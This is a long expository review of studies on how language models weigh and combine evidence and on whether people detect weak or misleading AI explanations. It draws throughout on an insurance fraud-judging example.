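On average, all the models updated in the right direction when a result clearly supported or contradicted the hypothesis. They were worse at giving the most relevant results the most weight. Biologists had ranked the types of evidence in advance. Among the trained models, the direct version of Ibis0 followed this ranking best, but its correlations with the ranking were only 0.18 to 0.37. In the drug experiments, Claude gave too much weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects across all genes, compared with measurements of the gene in question. The biologists' ranking could itself be wrong in places.

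### Training models to give honest probabilities

The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best (lowest) expected score only by stating the true probability. If a hypothesis has a 70% chance of being true, answering 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, while answering 50% gives 0.25 and answering 100% gives 0.30.

The researchers used the Brier score as the reward for two versions of Ibis0. They trained the third with another proper scoring rule. This version is a classifier, so it outputs a probability without writing it as text. Ibis0 did much better than Qwen3 on nearly every measure. Training made reasoning unnecessary for this task, since direct Ibis0 did slightly better than the version that reasoned first.

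The classifier had the best Brier score and the best ranking, but its updates were less accurate than those of the other two versions. A model can forecast well despite handling evidence poorly if it already knows a lot about the subject. In the genetics domain, the classifier gave the right answer an average probability of 73% before it read any evidence, and 16 results added only 5 percentage points.

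The improvement carried over only partly to new domains. When the researchers trained the classifier on two domains and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the gain in calibration but almost none of the gain in telling true hypotheses from false ones. The calibration gain may have carried over only because half the hypotheses in each domain were true. If an insurer trains a judge on burglary claims, its probabilities may therefore be wrong for car accidents.

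### The order and combination of evidence

The order in which a model reads the same facts should not affect its conclusion. To test this, the researchers put one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten and left the other nine unchanged. They also took a result that supported the hypothesis, made a copy with the effect reversed, and showed the model each result alone and then both together. The weight of the pair should equal the sum of the two separate weights. Both columns below are in decibans, and the ideal value is zero.

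| Model | Extra effect of coming first | Mismatch for an opposing pair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, direct | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| Ibis0, direct | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 4.16 |

The average effects of order were small. Even the classifier's 1 deciban changes the odds by only about a quarter, though this could matter near the threshold. Strong effects in individual cases could have cancelled out in these averages if they went in opposite directions.

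The models did worse on opposing pairs. Qwen3's mismatch of 7.54 decibans means that its odds were off by a factor of nearly 6. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly consistent, but its updates were too large. A judge can therefore combine evidence consistently and still misjudge the strength of each piece.

### Grading a clinical claim from one sentence

Some researchers have looked inside models for information about the strength of evidence that the models' answers may not show. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested 22 downloadable models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to grade the evidence behind short medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Separately, a simple classifier learned to predict the grade from each model's internal state as it processed the claim.

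The classifier's median accuracy was about 47%, compared with 22% for the models' stated grades. The comparison excludes six models that gave no usable grades without examples. Showing the models eight graded examples did not help. The stated grades were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (−0.03 without examples), while the classifier's predictions had a correlation of 0.34. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain a signal about evidence strength that they don't express.

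That conclusion overstates how well the models' internal states track the strength of evidence. The study compares both accuracies with the 25% expected from guessing among four grades, but 49% of the test claims were graded "low", so always answering "low" would have been more accurate than the typical classifier. The correlation is better evidence that the internal states contain useful information, but the study's own checks suggest that this information is mostly about vocabulary. A program that only counted words and letter sequences predicted the grades better than the internal states did, and adding the internal states to it made its predictions worse. The signal also disappeared when the classifier had to predict grades from a grading system it had not been trained on. The smallest model gave the best results, which would be surprising if the signal came from medical knowledge.

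The stated grades are also a poor test of judgment, because the models saw only the claim. A reader can't tell from "the supplement reduced knee pain" how many people took part or how the researchers assigned them to groups. More than 96% of the graded claims came from one database of trials, and their grades depended on how a trial's quality score compared with others in that database. Even a careful reader couldn't work out that comparison from one sentence. The classifier had an advantage because it learned from more than 14,000 graded claims.

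### Rating a whole paper with written criteria

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (August 2026) reports much more favorable results. Four models assessed 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes tumors in mice also causes breast cancer in people. The models read each paper in full and filled in a long questionnaire that explained the criteria for deciding whether a microbe causes cancer. Three experts answered the main questions about each paper, including those that asked them to rate its reliability and the strength of its evidence.

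The researchers tested whether adding a model's answers to the experts' answers reduced overall agreement. Adding answers from GPT-5 or the much smaller GPT-5 Nano did not reduce agreement, and agreement rose on multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the papers more favorably than the experts did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to do the same. The models' explanations rarely contained false statements, but they sometimes overlooked problems with the methods, such as a sample that was too small.

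This test is fairly easy to pass. Three experts and one model make six pairs of raters, and three of those pairs don't include the model, so its disagreements with the experts affect only half of the pairs in the average. With 24 papers, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the model and the experts were equally good. Nobody knows whether this virus causes breast cancer, so the study measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts or the model weighed the evidence correctly.

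The three tasks differ in several ways that could explain the contrast:

| | EDB-Bio | Clinical claims | Cancer virus papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model read | Results of related experiments | One sentence | A full paper |
| What it had to give | A probability | One of four grades | Ratings and written answers |
| What counted as correct | The hidden result | Mostly a trial's rank in a database | The experts' answers |

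The clinical models lacked the information they needed, while the models in the virus study had the paper and detailed criteria. Model size is a less convincing explanation for the difference in results, since GPT-5 Nano did about as well as GPT-5, and the largest clinical models did no better than small ones. But the two studies had no models in common, so a fairer comparison would require giving the clinical models the full trial reports and the grading rules.

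The results of the virus study are also compatible with those from EDB-Bio. A model can rate evidence 4 out of 5 without deciding how far it should change the odds. Two judges could both call missing receipts "moderate evidence" of fraud, even if one would double the odds and the other would multiply them by 8. If the insurer's threshold for investigating is a 10% chance of fraud, that difference could determine whether it investigates.

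### Calling an incomplete input sufficient

A judge also needs to notice when important evidence is missing. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim tested this in September 2026 (*I Don't Miss You, but I Do*) with ten models that can read both text and images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model received part of an input, such as a film's plot summary without its poster, and named the film's genres. It also predicted what it would answer if it also had the missing part, and judged whether the part it had was enough. The researchers then supplied the whole input and checked whether the answer changed.

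The other tasks were two kinds of math problem, each available as text or as an image, and questions about driving scenes with half the camera views missing. The figures are medians across the models and across the two parts that could be missing.

| Task | Predicted that the answer would change | Answer changed | Changes flagged in advance as "insufficient" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% |
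| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% | 58.6% |
| Network flow problems | 0% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Odd and even functions | 0% | 7.4% | 0% |

Answers changed more often than the models predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing part. In the other two, no answers changed. On the film genre task, the typical model had called its input sufficient in about 86% of the cases where the missing part changed its answer.

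Some of these changes were minor, since adding a single genre to a list counted as a new answer, but a looser rule still gave a median of 62.9%. The prompt may also have encouraged the models to predict no change, because it told them that repeating their answer was expected if the missing part would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed this hint for two models, the median prediction for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, still well below the actual rate.

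When models did call an input insufficient, the missing part often changed their answer. For driving scenes, the median share of answers that changed was 100%, compared with 28.7% for all inputs, so the warnings were informative, although there were only 55 questions. For films, the median was 77.6%, compared with 70.1% for all inputs, so a warning gave little more information than one issued at random.

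A changed answer shows that the partial input lacked output sufficiency, but the input may still have had evidential sufficiency. In the mathematics problems, the text and the image contained the same information, and either was enough to work out the answer. The models were therefore right that they had all the evidence they needed. Their answers changed because they could not read both versions equally well. The film and driving tasks are closer to the burglary claim, where a judge might call three reasons sufficient without having seen the police report.

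EDB-Bio includes a related test in which a model chooses which of 16 hidden results to reveal. Models that named the result they considered most useful gained at most 0.062 bits of information from it, where 1 bit is the uncertainty in a coin toss. Random choice gained 0.023 bits. When the researchers used Ibis0 to calculate how much each result could be expected to reduce its uncertainty, the gain rose to 0.155 bits. This comparison favors Ibis0, because the researchers also used it to measure the gain. Measured by the average probability given to the right answer, the method was only slightly better than asking Claude. But Ibis0 did no better than the other models when it named a result without the calculation, so even a well-calibrated model may need an explicit calculation to find which missing evidence matters most.

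### Calibrating a judge on past cases

An insurer could test a judge model on past claims whose outcomes it knows. The judge would read each file with the outcome removed and state a probability of fraud. If its Brier score is worse than the score from assigning every claim the average fraud rate, the insurer should not use its probabilities as they are.

The correction used in EDB-Bio, called Platt scaling, can then help. It needs only two numbers, a and c, which the insurer would estimate from the past claims:

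corrected odds = c × (stated odds)^a

The factor c corrects a general tendency to state odds that are too high or too low, and the exponent a makes the probabilities more or less extreme. Suppose the past claims give c = 1/3 and a = 1/2. If the judge states a 90% probability of fraud, the odds are 9, and the corrected odds are 1/3 × √9 = 1. The corrected probability is therefore 50%, which is enough for an investigation but far below the 90% threshold for refusing to pay.

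This correction does not change how the judge ranks claims by suspiciousness, so it can't fix a bad ranking. It also depends on having representative cases, and insurers usually learn the truth only about claims they investigated because they looked suspicious. Investigating a small random sample of the other claims would make the calibration more reliable. The insurer would also have to recalibrate if the kinds of claims changed.

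Good final probabilities don't guarantee good updates, as the Ibis0 classifier shows, so the insurer should test the updates separately. It could give the judge each file with and without the fact about the receipts, and compare the change in the odds with the likelihood ratio in the insurer's records. It could also move the police report from the beginning of the file to the end and see whether the probability changes. As with deletion tests, it should rerun unchanged files for comparison.

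The insurer could test whether the judge detects missing evidence by removing the police report from files where it matters and asking the judge whether the remaining evidence is enough. If the judge answers yes but its verdict changes when the report is restored, the insurer can't safely rely on such answers to decide when to stop looking for more evidence.

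## Whether people notice when an AI's reasons fall short

An insurer can test a judge model on past claims, but a person often still decides what to do with an AI system's recommendation. The claims handler is then the last person to check whether the three reasons in the burglary case are enough. Experiments suggest that people often accept poor explanations, but they do better when they have something easy to check.

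### Reasons with no content

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, 1978) describes an experiment on 120 people who were about to use a university photocopier. An experimenter asked to go first and gave no reason, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The request was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

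| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small request | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large request | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small request, but no better than giving no reason for a large one. People seem to have paid more attention to the reason when agreeing was more inconvenient. The percentages are imprecise because there were 120 people in six groups, and letting someone go first may show politeness more than belief.

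If claims handlers behave the same way, empty reasons will do the most harm at steps that seem minor to the handler. For example, a handler may need only one click to send a claim to investigators, but the customer may then wait weeks for the money.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested how empty explanations affect trust in software. Thirty people used a program that recommended food and got no explanation, an empty one or a real one. The empty explanations led to about as much trust as the real ones, but with around ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference.

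Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in a larger study, *Show me the evidence*, in which 208 people reviewed an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. One group received an "explanation" that only repeated what was already on the screen, such as "The AI system has judged this claim to be False, with 31% certainty." Participants rated its usefulness at 4.70 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.98 and 5.12 for two kinds of real explanation. Only the larger of those two differences was statistically significant.

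### Explanations that defend a wrong answer

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a misleading explanation does more harm than a wrong answer alone. 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change their ratings. Some participants saw only a label, such as "This is false", and others also saw an explanation. Everyone got a mixture of right and wrong feedback.

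GPT-3, a language model already outdated when the study appeared, wrote the explanations by completing "This is true because" or "This is false because". The researchers checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that if the explanation were true, the label would have to be correct. They broke each explanation into premises and inferences, judged its validity independently and discussed disagreements. They then discarded explanations until about half of the rest were valid. This left 28 headlines, each with one explanation for the right label and one for the wrong label.

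The table gives average final ratings, calculated from the study's regression results.

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right label and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Most of the harm came from the wrong label, which raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01, compared with the right label. Adding an explanation moved belief another 0.25 points in the wrong direction in both cases. Danry and colleagues give larger figures for this added effect, 0.32 and 0.72, but each is a single regression term, and the actual difference is the sum of several. Among another 610 people, who rated trivia statements, the explanations had no significant added effect.

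Invalid explanations were somewhat less convincing. When the label wrongly called a false headline true, the average rating was 2.58 with a valid explanation and 2.35 with an invalid one. When the label wrongly called a true headline false, validity made almost no difference (2.48 and 2.46). Validity also made no significant difference for trivia.

Even the difference for false headlines is uncertain. Each headline had only one explanation for the wrong label, so the valid and invalid explanations came with different headlines, and some headlines may simply have been harder to believe. The analysis also seems to include people who saw only a label, without an explanation. Danry and colleagues write that they left these people out, but their results table lists all 11,780 ratings, and the averages it implies match those of the full group. These people could not have reacted to whether an explanation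 was valid, so including them may have hidden part of a real effect, but it may also have mixed in differences between the headlines.

Participants who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were not significantly less affected by the explanations. When people saw only a wrong label, those who rated their own knowledge one standard deviation higher rated false headlines 0.16 points lower. When an explanation accompanied the wrong label, the difference shrank to 0.05. Danry and colleagues suggest that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may even be more likely to believe a false headline when an explanation defends it, but in their regression self-rated knowledge only stopped helping and did not clearly make people worse.

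An argument can also be logically invalid and still give enough evidence for its conclusion. Good evidence rarely makes a conclusion certain, so a person who rejected every invalid argument would reject most good evidence.

The paper's opening example is closer to the problem of insufficient reasons. A chatbot defends the claim that "vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis" by describing lyophilization (freeze-drying) and chromatography. Vaccine makers use both processes, but there is no evidence that they emit significant amounts of greenhouse gas. A reader who looked up the terms would find that the processes are real and might trust the conclusion more.

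### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how explanations and sources affect people when an AI system is right and when it is wrong. The 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", an invented assistant whose explanations came from ChatGPT. Participants did not know that Theta was wrong half the time. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

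| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

An explanation raised agreement by about 9 percentage points when Theta was right and about 7 when it was wrong, averaged over responses with and without sources. So explanations made people more willing to agree, but hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When responses had no sources, participants rated the quality of the justification at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

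Sources had a more useful effect. With the same averaging, they raised agreement by about 4 points when Theta was right and lowered it by about 8 when Theta was wrong. Most people still accepted the wrong answers, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right. That choice is also why participants agreed with a bare answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

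Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who opened at least one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. Opening sources may not explain the whole difference, since more careful people may have been more likely to open them. The sources were real, relevant and generally accurate, so a system that cites pages that don't support its claims might not help people as much.

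Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the system is right. In Kim and colleagues' results, adding one led to 6.5 more correct answers per 100 when Theta was right and 8.7 fewer when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same for a better assistant, explanations would increase correct answers overall once it was right more than 57% of the time. But if accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, it would have to be right more than about 92% of the time for explanations to help.

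Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. Those figures put Brazil's share at roughly half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't. They rated the contradictory justifications only slightly lower, at 5.13 compared with 5.59.

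Some people noticed these contradictions, and one participant worked out that Brazil's share was closer to 50%. But most accepted the wrong answers, even though the explanations contained the facts needed to reject them. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Contradictions should be easier to notice than insufficient reasons, because a reader can find a contradiction without knowing anything about the subject.

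Length can also mislead people. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people generally overestimated how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. Changing the explanations to express the model's own level of confidence made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A claims handler might likewise find three paragraphs about missing receipts more convincing than one sentence, although the missing receipts are equally strong evidence in both.

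### When an explanation makes checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether checking an AI system's answer is worth the effort, rather than automatically accepting it. If studying an explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, many people will accept the answer without checking.

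In five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of mazes. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to check. In a large maze, for example, finding the exit takes a long time, but checking whether a highlighted route runs into a wall takes only seconds. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

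This fits Buijsman's earlier observation that the few explanations that reduced overreliance made the advice easier to check. It also suggests which reasons a claims handler is likely to check well. If the system reports that two claims list the same serial number, the handler can compare the numbers immediately. But if it cites a missing receipt, reading the explanation more carefully won't help the handler judge that reason, because the claim file doesn't show how often honest customers lack receipts. The system could make that reason easier to check by showing the fraud rate among past claims with the same features.

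### Putting the evidence next to the answer

In the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, each participant saw eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict, its certainty and two boxes that opened on the same page to show the evidence behind the verdict. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The system judged this false with 31% certainty. The evidence showed that the claim was a misquotation. The original passage said this only of badly placed windmills, and added that one at a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less.

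The researchers compared explanations of the verdict, explanations of why the system was uncertain, and the empty restatements described above.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened both documents for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| Empty restatement | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts were not statistically significant. People who got the empty restatement were more likely to open all the evidence, which may be why they did about as well as the others. Overall, participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other kind of information. Only three of the 208 participants never opened any evidence.

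That is a much higher rate than in Kim and colleagues' study, where most people never opened a source. The difference may be because the evidence was easier to reach in the fact-checking study, but the tasks also differed. Warren and colleagues had no group without access to the evidence, so their results don't show how much the evidence improved decisions. Choosing "do more research" also had no downside for participants, while a claims handler who chooses it gets more work and keeps the customer waiting.

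People did not always judge the evidence well. The researchers did not tell participants where it came from, and some tried to guess the source from the writing. Several treated statistics as a sign of reliability even though they could not know who had produced them. Seeing the evidence therefore helps only if people can also judge its quality.

An early version of the study suggests another limit, which is that the AI's explanation may matter much less if a handler has time to read the whole file. Participants in that version judged whether each claim was true, and they concentrated on the evidence and often ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit to make people pay more attention to the AI.

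### Doubts, pauses and questions

Another approach is to change what people see according to how much they trust the system. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. For each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

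Trust strongly affected how the doctors responded when the AI disagreed with them. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then showed participants reasons to accept the AI's answer when trust was below 5, which reduced rejections of correct advice by 13% to 31% across three versions of the experiment. When trust was above 8, they showed reasons why the answer might be wrong, which reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23%. Showing these explanations every time worked less well, and always showing supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate.

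These results don't show that people judged the reasons well. GPT-4o wrote both supporting reasons and doubts for every possible answer, so people with high trust saw doubts about correct answers too. Simply making people with high trust wait 10 seconds before deciding also improved their decisions on the science questions. Part of the benefit of the doubts may therefore have come from slowing people down.

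The people with low trust whom Srinivasan and Thomason compared across groups may also not have been alike, because trust changed during the experiment and seeing explanations could change it further. The method would be hard to use in an insurance office, since participants learned the right answer and rated their trust after every problem. The researchers also tried to estimate trust from behavior alone, but their estimates were not accurate enough.

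An AI system can also make people think by asking questions. Danry and colleagues report that in their earlier study, an AI system turned its explanations into questions. People who got the questions were better at spotting logically flawed statements than people who got no help or people who got explanations from a system that was always correct. For the burglary claim, the system might ask "How many honest customers would still have these receipts?" instead of saying that the missing receipts are suspicious.

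*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) had a less encouraging result. The study tested six additions to an AI's advice by giving 108 people 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. One addition, a set of questions written by AI, did not significantly improve accuracy. But only 18 people received each addition, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The findings on text explanations are also unclear, because the abstract reports better accuracy while the results section seems to report no significant change.

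The clearer result is that, before participants saw any of these additions, wrong advice from the AI misled them about as often as right advice corrected them. People who had started with the right answer changed to a wrong one 46% of the time when the advice was wrong, and people who had started with a wrong answer corrected it 42% of the time when the advice was right.

The two studies of questions tested different skills. Participants in Danry and colleagues' study had to find flaws in an argument, and a well-chosen question can draw attention to those flaws. Chen and colleagues' participants needed to know which meal was better. Similarly, a question about receipts can remind a handler what to look up, but it can't supply the insurer's records.

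### Showing the assumption behind a reason

Many explanations leave out the step that connects the evidence to the conclusion. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026) describes an AI tool that Sweden's public employment service introduced in 2020 to help decide what support jobseekers should get. The tool lists ten factors that influenced each recommendation, such as how long the person has been unemployed and where they live, but doesn't show how each one contributed. One caseworker complained that it was sometimes impossible to tell "what tilts the scale" when the tool recommended against support.

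If an explanation lists a person's city but not whether it raised or lowered the estimate, the caseworker can't tell whether the city counts for or against the recommendation, let alone how strong a reason it is.

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that displays each claim, its evidence and the assumption that connects them as separate items. The software uses Toulmin's scheme to map arguments as a graph that people can edit. A language model can suggest changes, but they take effect only when a person accepts them. For the burglary claim, the evidence would be "the customer has no receipts" and the assumption might be "honest customers usually keep receipts." A handler could accept the evidence and reject the assumption.

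In one of the paper's examples, a researcher checks whether a redesigned cancer treatment helps patients. The software finds 16 pieces of evidence for the claim and 4 against. But 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice, and another only describes what the designers intended the drug to do. In a trial, tumors shrank in 27.7% of patients who received the new drug alongside an existing one and in 36.0% of those who received only the existing drug. The argument for the new treatment depends on the assumption that results in mice carry over to people, which none of the papers states. Once the software displays that assumption, the researcher narrows the claim to mice.

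The example also shows why a count of supporting items can mislead. A reader who saw only "16 for, 4 against" might conclude that the treatment works, even though one good trial in patients can outweigh many studies in mice.

Four professionals who tried the software in guided sessions all distinguished what a piece of evidence supports from how much it should count. A lawyer gave more weight to recent rulings and higher courts, and an immunologist gave less to papers that had not been peer reviewed. Vink and colleagues suggest that language models could collect such details while people decide how much they matter.

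The sessions did not test whether the software helps people catch weak arguments. The developers wrote the cancer example, and none of the four professionals had to find a flaw without guidance. A test would give some people the graph and others the same argument as ordinary text, then compare how many in each group noticed the missing step from mice to patients.

### Testing people with reasons of different strengths

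Few of these experiments varied how well the reasons supported the conclusion. Langer and Eiband compared empty reasons with real ones, and Danry and colleagues compared valid arguments with invalid ones. Kim and colleagues varied whether an explanation was present, but the contradictions in the explanations were accidental. Steyvers varied how long explanations were and how much confidence they expressed, and Vasconcelos varied how hard explanations were to check. The studies by Warren, Srinivasan and Chen varied the kind of help people received or when they received it. None of these experiments gave people true, relevant reasons of several known strengths for the same conclusion.

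Most of these studies also measured success by whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. By that measure, a claims handler who accepts three weak reasons for calling a claim fraudulent succeeds if the claim is in fact fraudulent. To test whether people notice weak support, researchers would need to include weak reasons for right answers and strong reasons for wrong ones.

An insurer could run such an experiment with its own past claims. Suppose 5% of claims are fraudulent, and handlers read explanations of similar length that each give three true reasons. The reasons have a combined likelihood ratio of 2 in the first set of explanations, 12 in the second and 171 in the third, so the correct probabilities of fraud are about 10%, 39% and 90%. If handlers answered 40% every time, their average would be close to the correct average of 46%, but they would not be distinguishing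 weak reasons from strong ones.

The experiment should also separate two possible causes of failure. Handlers may not know how common each feature is among honest and fraudulent claims, or they may know but combine the figures badly. Giving half of them the insurer's figures would show which problem matters more. If those handlers did much better, the insurer could add the figures to its explanations. If they still answered 40% every time, it would be safer to have software calculate the probability.
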